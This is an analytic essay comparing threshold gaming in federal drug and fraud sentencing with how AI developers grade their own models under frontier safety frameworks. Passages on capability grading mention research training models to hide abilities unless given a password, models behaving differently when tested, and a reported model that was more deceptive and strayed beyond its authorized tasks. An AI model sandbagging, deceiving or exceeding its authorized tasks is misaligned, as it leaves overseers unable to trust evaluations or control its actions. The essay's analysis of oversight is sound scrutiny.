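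The drug weight used at sentencing is often more than the police seized. If the seizure doesn't reflect the scale of the offense, the court approximates the quantity. Informants can testify to other sales, and prosecutors can attribute a whole group's sales to one member of a conspiracy. Like the loss in a fraud case, the weight is an estimate that the lawyers help to produce.

Until 2010, 50 grams of crack cocaine triggered a ten-year minimum sentence. That August, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold to 280 grams. The new number is unusually useful for research because almost nobody had a reason to record it before the Act. The other drug thresholds are round figures such as 500 grams, where cases would cluster even without a threshold because people round.

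Cody Tuttle's *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (2025), in the *Review of Economic Studies*, compared the weights in 50,273 crack cases from before and after the change. The share of cases with a weight from 280 grams up to 290 rose from 0.5 percent under the old law to 3.8 percent under the new one. That is about 300 more of the 9,020 people in the later years than the old rate would have produced.

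The share in that narrow band rose by 3.4 percentage points among Black and Hispanic defendants and by 1.4 points among white defendants. The later data included only 544 white defendants, about nine of them in the band, so the gap might have been due to chance. To check, Tuttle ran 500 trials that randomly assigned white defendants to the band at the rates seen for Black and Hispanic defendants. A gap as large as the real one appeared in six trials.

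The older records suggest that Black and Hispanic defendants did not simply deal in larger amounts. Before 2010 no mandatory minimum began between 60 and 280 grams, and the weights recorded in that range had nearly the same distribution for Black and Hispanic defendants as for white defendants. The gap also persisted among defendants with similar schooling and among those with similar criminal histories, though less clearly for those with the longest records. The increase for Black and Hispanic defendants was greater in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. Tuttle regards that as only suggestive evidence of prejudice, because unmeasured differences between cases could still play a part.

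Tuttle then looked for who had shifted the drug weights. Drug seizures showed no pile at 280 grams, which counts against both dealers and police as the cause, and surveys showed no matching change in drug use or selling. In Florida, the share of heavy cases stayed level in the state system while the pile grew in the federal courts. The pile appeared once cases reached federal prosecutors. In their case files, the share of cases in the band rose by 7.8 percentage points after 2010. Many of those files record no weight, and if none of the cases without a weight belonged in the band, the rise was 2.4 points.

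The files also identify the lead prosecutor. Of the prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010, 29.7 percent had a larger share of cases at the ten-year line than used to be normal. With so few cases each, a single case is usually enough to put someone in that group. Tuttle therefore tried methods that allow for chance, which gave estimates between 22 and 30 percent. Prosecutors who had clustered cases at the line in one district tended to do so after moving to another. Their new colleagues began doing it more, and continued after the newcomer had left.

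In June 2013 the Supreme Court made the practice harder by holding, in *Alleyne v. United States*, that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises a mandatory minimum. Until then, judges had found the weight by a preponderance of the evidence, as they still do for fraud losses. The share of prosecutors' case files in the band fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016.

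We would expect a fall of about a quarter if some of the weights had rested on evidence too thin for a jury. It is less certain that the fall began with the decision. Tuttle's estimates of the drop around that date are large but imprecise, and in the narrowest window, 60 days on either side, they are compatible with no change. That August the attorney general also told prosecutors to stop charging trigger weights against some nonviolent defendants, but more than two thirds of the people in the band had criminal records too long to benefit.

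After 2010, defendants with 270 to 280 grams, just below the threshold, got 9.6 years on average, and those with 280 to 290 got 11.4. The Act still shortened crack sentences by about 1.3 years on average, but it would have shortened them more if prosecutors had not responded to it.

### Up to the line or down to it

Cases can cluster just above a threshold for two reasons. Prosecutors may have pushed lighter cases up to it, which lengthens sentences, or defendants with much heavier cases may have bargained their weights down to it, which shortens them. The cluster would look the same either way.

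Bjerk (2017), in *Mandatory Minimums and the Sentencing of Federal Drug Crimes*, took the second view. Among more than 63,000 cases from fiscal 2011 and 2012, he found more defendants just above the thresholds than just below them for each of the five main drugs. He thought it "very unlikely" that prosecutors could negotiate a weight upward to reach a threshold, because a defendant would have no obvious reason to agree.

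If defendants had bargained their weights down, the share of cases above 290 grams should have fallen after 2010, whereas if prosecutors had pushed weights up, the share below 280 should have fallen. Tuttle found that the share between 50 and 280 grams fell by 2.7 percentage points, equal to 80 percent of the rise at the 280-gram threshold, though the margin of error runs from 48 to 114 percent. The share above 290 rose slightly. The cluster at the threshold was also about twice as large among cases that went to trial, where there was no plea bargain to produce it.

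The upward movement in weights could also have an innocent explanation. Before 2010, a prosecutor who could prove 50 grams had little reason to keep counting, but afterward had a strong one, so the new weights could be accurate. Tuttle replies that the missing cases should then have come from the band just above 50 grams, whose share fell by only half a percentage point. This doesn't fully rule out that explanation, because a prosecutor who had stopped at 150 grams might also have resumed counting. The decline after *Alleyne* is better evidence against it, since well-proved weights should have survived a stricter standard.

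Bjerk found that crossing a crack threshold did not lengthen sentences on average in 2011 and 2012. Tuttle reproduced that result, and found a penalty of about two years only after adding later cases, from after the guidelines became more lenient below the threshold. Yet cases were already clustered at the threshold in the early years. Prosecutors may have wanted the threat of a ten-year minimum as leverage in plea talks, even if it seldom changed the sentence, but neither study shows whether they did.

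Work on other drugs favors the view that cases are pushed up to the threshold. Cooper's draft paper *The Power of Minimum Sentencing* (2022) found, across five drugs, that 83 percent of cases exactly at the higher threshold included a conspiracy charge, compared with 45 to 47 percent of cases on either side. Conspiracy charges are the main way to add other people's drugs to a defendant's total. When the First Step Act of 2018 made some mandatory minimums less severe, the cluster of cases at the threshold shrank in parts of the country, and more cases involving minority defendants appeared just below it.

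Tuttle's side finding most relevant to the loss table concerns the guidelines' own drug table, which is separate from the mandatory minimums and generally adds two levels per row, as the loss table does. Tuttle saw no bunching at the drug table's thresholds, and no shift when they moved in 2010. The evidence is only a footnote about one drug, but it suggests that lawyers push hardest against thresholds that bind the judge, and those in the loss table have not bound judges since 2005.

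### The evidence on loss amounts

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fraud cases cluster at the loss table's thresholds.

The records would allow such a test. For fiscal years 2003 to 2012, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) had an exact loss for about 85 percent of the people sentenced under §2B1.1 with the two-level table, or some 63,500 cases. The missing 15 percent could matter, because they may include cases in which the parties agreed on a row of the table instead of a figure. Rounding would also be a problem, but a researcher could get around it as Tuttle did, by using changes in the thresholds. The Commission moved them in 2015 and again in 2026, and $550,000 was a threshold only between those dates. If a cluster of cases just below $550,000 appeared in 2016 and vanished in 2027, rounding would not explain it.

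The existing evidence mostly concerns fact bargaining, where the two sides agree on a version of the facts that produces the sentencing range they want. But a policy statement in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) requires a written stipulation (a statement of facts that both sides accept) to set out the actual conduct and "not contain misleading facts". Judges are also not bound by a stipulation. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld a judge's own loss finding against a defendant named Neilsen, who had relied on the figure in the plea agreement. In the same agreement, Neilsen had promised to pay more than $6.2 million in restitution, which the court thought reflected the actual losses.

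Lawyers negotiate using the fraud table's loss thresholds. In *United States v. Dickler*, a 1995 U.S. Court of Appeals case, a plea agreement put the loss at more than $120,000 and less than $500,000, both of which were thresholds in the table at the time. The table shaped how the parties described the loss, though that doesn't make the description false.

Prosecutors sometimes have reasons to want a low loss figure. Hewitt's *Fifty Shades of Gray*, a study of major white-collar cases in the federal court in Manhattan, notes that a prosecutor who finds the loss table too harsh could bargain over the figure that goes into the probation officer's report. It gives no evidence of how often prosecutors do this.

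The only figure for the scale of the practice comes from a pre-2005 study. Criminal Legal News' *Fictional Pleas and Hidden Departures* reports that the study found the parties got around the guidelines in 20 to 30 percent of cases. This is not the share of fraud losses that lawyers have adjusted, because it covers every method of avoidance and dates from when the guidelines were mandatory and the parties had more to gain by avoiding them.

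Ordinary sentencing statistics would not reveal the adjustments either. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, point out that most studies compare sentences with the guideline range, although the range depends on charging, bargaining and fact-finding. If the parties understate a loss and the judge sentences within the resulting range, the case looks compliant. Starr and Rehavi instead started their comparison at arrest. In non-drug cases they found sentences about 10 percent longer for Black men than for similar white men, and prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimums accounted for at least half of that gap.

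State theft law is closer to the loss table in that its thresholds are in dollars. Every state sets a value above which a theft becomes a felony. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Princeton thesis, used police reports to test whether the recorded values of stolen goods cluster at those thresholds. They do, though rounding explains part of the pattern. When Virginia raised its threshold from $200 to $500 in 2018 and to $1,000 in 2020, recorded values became more concentrated around the new threshold, with a larger increase above it than below.

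A thief who knew the law would stay below the limit, so an excess of values above it suggests that the cause is whoever priced the goods, such as the store, the victim or the police officer. The thesis found the same effect in Fairfax County, where prosecutors decided in 2020 not to charge thefts under $1,500 as felonies. Values there clustered around $1,500, although the state's limit was $1,000.

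Four economists studied forty states that raised their limits. One of them explains in Economist Writing Every Day's *Better Stealing than Dealing* (2025) that they had to give up a standard test, which compares cases just above and just below the line, because there was too much bunching. They also found that thefts increased after a limit went up.

Other studies find little change in what thieves take. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Can Safely Raise Their Felony Theft Thresholds, Research Shows* (2018) reports that the average value of goods reported stolen in South Carolina stayed at about $200 after the state doubled its limit to $2,000. That average is a poor guide to thefts near $1,000 or $2,000, which are rare. Jackson's *Punishment and Crime*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, looked only at thefts between the old and new limits and found that their average value rose by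 2 percent within 120 days. The clustering is therefore probably due more to the people who record the values than to the thieves. In federal fraud cases, too, lawyers with a stake in the result help produce the figure, which is a reason to run the test but doesn't establish what it would find.

### Who can steer an AI grade

In a fraud case, the prosecution argues for a higher loss figure, the defense argues for a lower one, and a judge decides. When a developer grades its own model, usually nobody with equal access argues for a higher grade. A higher tier brings extra safeguards, paperwork and sometimes delay. A grade that is too low does the developer no harm until something goes wrong, although a serious accident would harm it a great deal.

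The developer chooses the tests and decides which results count as "significantly help" or "replace a researcher". Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could not do an entry-level researcher's job, based partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could. They were well placed to judge, but they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

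The developer also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that additions such as better prompts and tools often improve a model's score as much as training with five times the computation would. A tester who leaves them out will get a lower grade without falsifying anything. A developer could also hide a model's abilities deliberately. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and instructed others to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on the rest. These experiments are not evidence that any company has done this.

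Companies have chosen what to submit to a test when they stood to gain from a high score. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the one people could download. Meta had labeled it experimental, but LMArena objected that this was not what it expected of developers and changed its rules. In tests for dangerous abilities, companies benefit from a low score instead, and the public has no ranking to check.

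Developers also choose the timing of tests. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine models, instead of the months they would once have had, and that some tests used earlier versions than the one released. OpenAI replied that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. METR wrote that it had a short time to test OpenAI's o3 model and gave the model simple tools. Short testing periods and simple tools tend to make a model look weaker, whatever the reason for them. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which distorts the grade without any decision by the developer.

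### Disputed calls in 2025 and 2026

Several disputes have been about whether a rule applied to a model at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and published a card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an international summit in 2024, and Google said it was keeping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. In each case, the company's own label for the model determined what it had to publish and when.

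In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity but, the group said, had released it without the protections against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework lists for that tier. OpenAI answered that those protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that its tests indicated GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

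The dispute therefore depended on a second ability, for which OpenAI had chosen the tests, and on an interpretation of OpenAI's own text. That interpretation may well be what the drafters meant, but it was also the one that allowed the release to go ahead, and an outsider can't tell from the documents which consideration came first.

METR disagreed with Anthropic about what the evidence showed on the early warning threshold for automated research, but it did not accuse the company of arranging the result. Anthropic's reversal on the main threshold in November is also hard to reconcile with gaming. A company seeking a low grade would not have told investors that it had met the threshold, although companies also have a reason to disclose in a prospectus, because investors can sue over omissions.

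When Anthropic and OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent the higher grade as a precaution in 2025, the safeguards were ready at release, so the grade delayed neither model. Either company may have prepared responsibly, or it may have been willing to assign the higher grade only once doing so caused little disruption. Seeing how a company graded a model that reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready would help distinguish these explanations.

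There is public proof that developers control the measurement and that several have read an ambiguous rule in their own favor, but none that any has deliberately held down a dangerous-capability result. Statistics cannot settle this as they did for crack, because Tuttle had 9,020 cases after the threshold moved, while the leading developers together release a few dozen models a year, under thresholds that differ by company.

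### Limits on computing power

Some laws use a number that is easier to check. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. A developer plans the size of a training run months ahead, so it could stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and stay outside SB 53's definition.

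No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a training run small to stay under a threshold. The closest case is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5 half a year earlier. The better explanation is that OpenAI was getting more improvement from extra training after the main run, which it could do faster on a smaller model. SB 53 was also not yet law.

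Chipmakers, on the other hand, have openly designed products to fit under a legal threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 transferred data at exactly 600. Within weeks the company was selling Chinese customers the A800, much the same chip with the transfer speed cut to 400, and said publicly that it met the government's test. This was legal, and the government rewrote the rule a year later.

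A training run that stopped short of a limit would be much harder to notice than a new chip. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and outside estimates are rough. The EU requires a developer to notify regulators within two weeks of a model reaching its threshold, or of learning that it will, but not when a run ends just below it.

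## How the table drifted and judges stopped following it

A lawyer or developer who steers a measurement moves one case across a threshold. The people who write the rules can change the grade of every later case by moving the threshold or changing what happens to those who cross it. Between 1987 and 2003, the U.S. Sentencing Commission rewrote the loss table three times, each time lengthening sentences for large frauds. Many judges stopped following the table's result once they were free to disregard it.

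### Six versions of one table

The table below shows how the sentencing range changed for one offense, a fraud of just over $20 million by a first offender with no adjustments other than loss. The first three ranges come from *How the Economic Loss Guideline Lost its Way*, by the defense lawyers Boss and Kapp. The last three apply the same method to later manuals.

| Year | Top row of the table | Offense level for the $20 million fraud | Range (months) |
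|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | More than $5 million, add 11 | 6 + 11 = 17 | 24–30 |
| 1989 | More than $80 million, add 18 | 6 + 16 = 22 | 41–51 |
| 2001 | More than $100 million, add 26 | 6 + 22 = 28 | 78–97 |
| 2003 | More than $400 million, add 30 | 7 + 22 = 29 | 87–108 |
| 2015 | More than $550 million, add 30 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 70–87 |
| 2026 | More than $750 million, add 30 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 70–87 |

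For its first guidelines, the Commission studied probation officers' reports on 10,000 past cases. For most crimes it set the ranges close to the sentences judges had been giving. Boss and Kapp write that for fraud, the Commission left out the half of cases that had ended in probation, then set its ranges above the average of the remaining prison terms.

Leaving out the probation cases makes a large difference. If half of a group got probation and the other half averaged 20 months in prison, the average for the whole group is 10 months, but a baseline that leaves out the first half would be 20 months.

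The Commission wanted judges to send more fraud offenders to prison, and it wanted to end a pattern in which "blue collar" thieves got longer sentences than "white collar" fraudsters. Congress had also told it that past sentences often understated how serious crimes were, so it was entitled to depart from past practice. But it never explained how it chose the new numbers. In a 1998 book that judges still quote, Kate Stith and José Cabranes asked why a bank robber who happens to be handed $15,000 should get a different sentence from one who is handed $5,000.

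The 1989 increase followed the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of American lenders failed, some because of fraud. The Commission raised the offense levels for losses above $40,000 and added four rows above $5 million. There was a good argument for the new rows, because under the 1987 table a $6 million fraud and a $600 million fraud both added 11 levels.

In 2001 the Commission merged its guidelines for theft, fraud and property damage, and made each row of the table worth two levels instead of one. Part of that increase was not new, because judges had already been adding 2 levels separately for any fraud that took more than minimal planning, as nearly every large fraud does, and the new table absorbed those levels. Counting those levels, the $20 million fraud went from level 24 to 28, and its range from 51–63 months to 78–97. A planned fraud of $15,000 dropped from level 11 to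 10. Boss and Kapp say some supporters of the change also wanted fraud sentences to match drug sentences, which Boss and Kapp consider a bad model.

The 2003 increase came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act raised the maximum sentence for wire fraud from five years to twenty. The Commission then raised the base level from 6 to 7 for crimes with a twenty-year maximum and added two rows at the top of the loss table.

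The range for a $20 million fraud has fallen only once since then, in 2015, when the Commission adjusted the thresholds for inflation. Boss and Kapp write that the 2015 amendment also increased the penalties, but in the tables they print, the points for each row stayed the same and the thresholds rose.

The lower range is also less lenient than it looks, because $20 million buys less than it used to. $20 million in 1987 was worth about $45 million in 2020, by Boss and Kapp's inflation figure, and would be worth more today. A loss of that size now adds 22 levels, for a range of 87 to 108 months. So for a crime of the same real value, the two inflation adjustments have only kept the sentence where the 2003 amendment put it.

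Inflation made the table harsher without a vote. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), the Commission had last adjusted the dollar amounts in 2015. Over the next eleven years, prices rose by about 36 percent while the thresholds stayed the same. Stealing $500,000 worth of machinery in 2015 added 12 levels, for a range of 30 to 37 months. By 2025 the same machinery would have cost about $680,000, and stealing it added 14 levels, for a range of 37 to 46 months.

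According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment*, 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal 2024 would have received lower sentences if the 2026 adjustment had been in effect. That is fewer than the 1,850 who would have dropped a row of the loss table alone, probably because judges had already given many of them probation or a term well below the range, so a lower range would not have changed their sentences.

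### How the other points pile up

In *United States v. Adelson* (2006), Judge Jed Rakoff explained how high the total can go when other provisions add to the points for loss.

Richard Adelson was the president of Impath, a public company that specialized in cancer testing. Members of its accounting staff had been overstating its financial results. Adelson found out late, hid the fraud, and signed false filings. A jury convicted him on five counts and acquitted him on seven related to earlier filings.

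Prosecutors put the loss at $260 million, because Impath's shares fell by 88 percent when the company disclosed the irregularities. An accounting professor hired by the defense replied that too many other things had hurt the shares for anyone to say how much of the fall the fraud had caused. Judge Rakoff used intended loss instead. He estimated that Adelson, when he joined the fraud, would have foreseen a further fall of at least 20 percent, which came to about $59 million.

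| Reason for the points | Prosecutors | Judge Rakoff |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 7 | 6 |
| Loss | 28 | 24 |
| More than 250 victims | 6 | 6 |
| Officer of a public company | 4 | 4 |
| Leading role | 4 | 4 |
| Sophisticated means | 2 | 2 |
| Endangering the company's finances | 2 | 0 |
| Obstructing justice | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **55** | **46** |

The sentencing table ends at level 43, which means life in prison. Both totals were at least that high, so the recommended sentence for a 40-year-old with no criminal record was life either way, even though a nine-level difference would normally more than double the range. The only limit was the 85 years his five counts allowed.

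Several of these points count much the same fact. When the president of a public company helps hide an accounting fraud, he is an officer, he will usually count as a leader, thousands of shareholders lose money, and the accounting is complicated. Those are also the reasons the loss is large. Boss and Kapp call this double counting. The separate provisions do have a purpose, because the features don't always occur together. For example, one person with a forged letter could take $59 million from a single bank.

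The overlap does the most damage at high levels, because each added level raises the range by a percentage rather than a fixed number of months. For a first offender, the two-level increase for sophisticated means adds 8 months to the bottom of the range at level 20 and 24 months at level 30.

Without his 16 extra points, Adelson would have been at level 30, with a range of 97 to 121 months. Without the 24 points for loss, he would have been at level 22, with a range of 41 to 51 months. Judge Rakoff gave him 42 months and ordered him to pay $50 million in restitution. The sentence falls within the range without the loss points, but Rakoff based it instead on Adelson's late entry into the fraud, his record before it, and his motive, which was fear of what exposure would do to the company.

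The prosecutors did not really defend the recommendation either. Justice Department policy obliged them to ask for a sentence within the guidelines, but when the judge asked whether they wanted Adelson to spend the rest of his life in prison, they avoided a direct answer. They still appealed the 42-month sentence. In *United States v. Adelson* (2008), the Second Circuit upheld it and said that courts should review such decisions in financial cases "especially deferentially" if the judge has explained them well.

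Other judges soon cited the case. In *United States v. Parris* (2008), Judge Frederic Block sentenced two men to 60 months each, although the range was 360 months to life. The loss was about $2.5 million.

In 2015 the Commission softened one of the provisions that hurt Adelson. The largest increases for victims now depend on how many suffered substantial financial hardship, and a large number of victims alone adds 2 levels. With that change and the points in the 2025 manual, he would be at level 41, and the guidelines would still recommend at least 27 years (324 to 405 months).

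### What judges did with the range

In fiscal 2025, 41 percent of theft and fraud sentences fell within the guideline range, compared with 51.5 percent of all federal sentences, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Judges varied downward in another 40 percent of theft and fraud cases, cutting the sentence by an average of 56 percent. In 14 percent, the judge went below the range because the defendant had helped the government prosecute someone else, and those cuts averaged 69 percent. Judges varied upward in 2 percent.

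The gap between recommended and actual sentences grew gradually. *Judging Federal White-Collar Fraud Sentencing* (Bennett, Levinson and Hioki, 2017) cites Commission figures showing that in 2003 the average guideline minimum and the average sentence under the fraud guideline were both 10 months. By 2012 the minimum had risen to 29 months and the sentence to 22. In fiscal 2025 they were 33 and 23. Judges have kept sentences well below the recommendation, but the average sentence has still more than doubled since 2003. Larger frauds explain some of the increase, as the median loss rose from $18,414 in 2003 to $95,408 in 2012.

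Judges follow the range least often when the loss is large. The latest figures on how often they do so at each loss level appear to be from 2012, since the Commission's fiscal 2025 tables show only how many people were in each row. In 2012, 84.1 percent of sentences were within the range when the loss was $5,000 or less, compared with 26.8 percent when it was between $7 million and $20 million. None of the nine people sentenced for losses above $400 million got a sentence within the range. Their average guideline minimum was 293 months, and their average sentence was 125 months.

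Those figures seem to show that judges trust the table less as the loss grows, and some judges have said so. But a defendant can also get a sentence below the range by cooperating, and Hewitt separated the two causes. She studied Manhattan cases from 2002 to 2012 with losses above $30,000. About 70 percent of the sentences were within the range before *Booker* made the guidelines advisory, but only 30 to 40 percent were from 2009 to 2012. Judges went from cutting sentences on their own initiative in about 10 percent of cases to doing so in about half, and these cuts averaged 50 to 70 percent of the minimum.

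The judges in that court made such cuts about equally often for small and large losses, but cooperation was more common when losses were larger. Large frauds may involve more insiders whose testimony prosecutors need. Hewitt also suggests that cooperation can increase the recorded loss, because prosecutors in Manhattan expect cooperators to admit everything they did, including losses that investigators hadn't found. Part of the fall in compliance at the top of the table therefore comes from how prosecutors build cases. Only 58 of the sentences after *Booker* involved more than $20 million, so the result for the largest frauds is uncertain.

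Boss and Kapp found that from 2015 to 2019, judges varied downward on their own initiative for 28 to 30 percent of first offenders under the fraud guideline, compared with 18 to 20 percent of first offenders overall. The average was 20.5 percent in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, and 42.6 percent in the Seventh, which includes Illinois. States differed more, with 13.3 percent in North Dakota and 54.5 percent in neighboring Montana.

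The state figures need some caution. Boss and Kapp did not adjust for differences between cases, and a state with more large frauds would probably have more variances even if its judges thought like judges elsewhere. Some states also had very few cases. Delaware, where only about 13 percent of first offenders got a sentence within or above the range, had 17 cases under the fraud guideline in 2012. The circuits have many more cases, so the gap between them is better evidence.

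### An experiment with 240 judges

Real cases differ in ways that statistics miss, so Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa, and his colleagues gave the same case to 100 federal district judges, who sentence people for federal felonies, 80 federal magistrate judges, who don't, and 59 state trial judges. (These add up to 239, but the paper's stated total is 240.) Each judge read a report on a company director with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty to a securities fraud of about $7 million.

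The report put the loss between $6.8 million and $7.2 million because some records were missing. The table then had a line between two rows at $7 million, and the judges got one wide range, 151 to 235 months, that covered both possibilities. A plea agreement required them to stay within it. The researchers also varied the defendant's name and religion to test for bias, but this made no significant difference across the judges as a whole.

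Three quarters of the district judges chose 151 months, the lowest sentence available, as did 55 percent of the magistrate judges and 27 percent of the state judges. Their average sentences were 158, 165 and 175 months, respectively. The averages for district judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents differed by less than a month.

So many people chose the lowest option that a good number of them would probably have gone lower if allowed, though the experiment can't show how much lower. It also tested only one case, and the judges were volunteers, some of whom may have taken part because sentencing already bothered them. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that experience matters. District judges work with this guideline regularly, and they were the least willing to go above its minimum.

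### Whether the overrides repaired the table

Adelson supports the view that judges repaired the table. Nobody in the courtroom was prepared to argue openly for a life sentence, and because the guidelines were advisory, the judge could avoid imposing one. The size of the cuts also supports this view. In 2012 the average sentence was about three quarters of the average minimum for losses between $1 million and $2.5 million, but less than half of it for losses above $400 million. Judges made the deepest cuts in the rows the Commission had raised most. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), a crack cocaine case, the Supreme Court gave judges a legal basis for such cuts by holding that they may disagree with a guideline that does not rest on evidence about past sentences and national experience. Boss and Kapp think the fraud guideline fits that description.

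The objection to these discounts is that judges applied them unevenly. A uniform discount would in effect have been a new table. Suppose two people both have a range that starts at 46 months. One judge stays at the bottom of the range and imposes 46 months. The other judge gives the average downward variance and imposes about 20. Congress created the guidelines to prevent that kind of difference.

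The two cases may differ more than their ranges do, so a better comparison is needed. Judges in the same courthouse usually get their cases at random, so their caseloads should be similar over time. Crystal Yang, an economist and law professor at Harvard, used this in 2014 to compare judges before and after *Booker* across all crimes, and found that the differences between them had doubled.

This is strong evidence that judges sentence less equally when they have more freedom. It doesn't show that the old system treated people equally, since lawyers could bargain over the facts used to set the range. The experiment with 240 judges also shows that equality can have a drawback. A binding minimum led three quarters of the district judges to the same sentence, but that sentence was probably longer than many of them thought right.

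Both sides therefore have a point, because the overrides probably corrected the average sentence but made individual sentences less equal. Boss and Kapp argue that the inequality grew out of the excessive ranges, since the more excessive a range seems, the more judges depart from it, and they do so by different amounts. Consistent with this, judges follow the table most closely at the lowest losses, where the ranges are mild, though a range of 0 to 6 months is also easy to comply with.

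If that is right, the remedy is a better table. Boss and Kapp would return to the 1987 version, with one level per row and thresholds raised for inflation. Under their proposal, the $20 million fraud would have a range of 27 to 33 months. But the 1987 table drew on sentences from the early 1980s, many of which Congress had thought too lenient. A table that copied today's sentences would have a similar problem, because the present ranges still influence judges. Hewitt reviews research showing that even an arbitrary starting number pulls people's judgments toward it.

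### How AI frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

A developer can revise its frontier safety framework whenever it likes, without the votes and congressional review that a change to the loss table needs. The table below lists the main changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made to their frameworks in two years. The last column is a judgment about whether each change tightens or loosens the company's commitments.

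| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended a security level for each threshold, and said that its own adoption might depend on rivals | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a higher weapons threshold and split the automated research threshold in two | Slightly tighter |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion and the two lowest levels, and added a clause on rivals | Mostly looser |
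| May 2025 | Anthropic | Took sophisticated insiders out of the scope of its ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and extended safety cases to some internal uses | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaced its promise to pause with plans and industry recommendations, and began regular Risk Reports | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
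| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed the automated research threshold to exclude AI that only offsets a slowdown | Looser |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Introduced safety cases, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release | Tighter |

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped levels it did not use and a risk that no longer met its criteria. Google DeepMind said its manipulation threshold built on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. It also looked at internal use, reasoning that a model able to speed up AI research could be dangerous before any customer has it.

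Anthropic's February 2026 change is the most important in the table because the promise to pause had been the best-known part of its policy. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front, and it gave three other reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than it had hoped, and no company could achieve the strictest security in its plan alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors went ahead.

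These reasons are plausible, and evidence that the tests are imprecise supports the first. But all of them are reasons for a weaker commitment. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could instead be more careful, as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

In May 2025, Anthropic slightly narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, the first model to which that standard applied. Stopping a skilled employee who already has access to a model's weights is much harder than stopping an outside thief, so Anthropic may have changed the standard to fit its defenses because it could not yet meet the old one.

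OpenAI and Anthropic have protected their thresholds against one kind of drift, in which the baseline for comparison moves as AI improves. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline year serves the same purpose as adjusting the loss table for inflation.

### Overrides by developers

The clauses about rivals bring back the moving comparison, because they tie a company's safeguards to what others have already released. OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind lists no such conditions in its statement. It says that some safeguards do little good unless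 the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on others.

The argument for these clauses is that a model adds less danger if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But each company would judge its rival's safeguards from the outside, with a commercial reason to find them weak. Two companies with the same clause could also each lower their safeguards in response to the other. OpenAI's last condition would slow this, since neither could drop to the other's level. No developer appears to have announced using such a clause, so it is unknown how much these clauses would weaken safeguards in practice.

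Developers have also been stricter than their tiers required. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

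This decision overrode OpenAI's grading system. The High and Critical tiers grade what a model could do, but OpenAI held this model back because of how it behaved. A more capable model that behaved better could have had the same grade or a higher one and still been released. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by weeks. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on November 30, also went beyond its written commitments.

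Judges face more outside scrutiny than developers when they override a grade. Judge Rakoff had to calculate Adelson's range before he could reject it, and he gave his reasons in open court. He then wrote them out, because the appeals court had just said that judges must give specific reasons in writing. The government appealed, and three other judges reviewed the sentence. The public knows OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra only from what the company and reporters have said. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI would also shelve a model with similar results if a competitor were about to release a better one.

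### Which way AI frameworks drift

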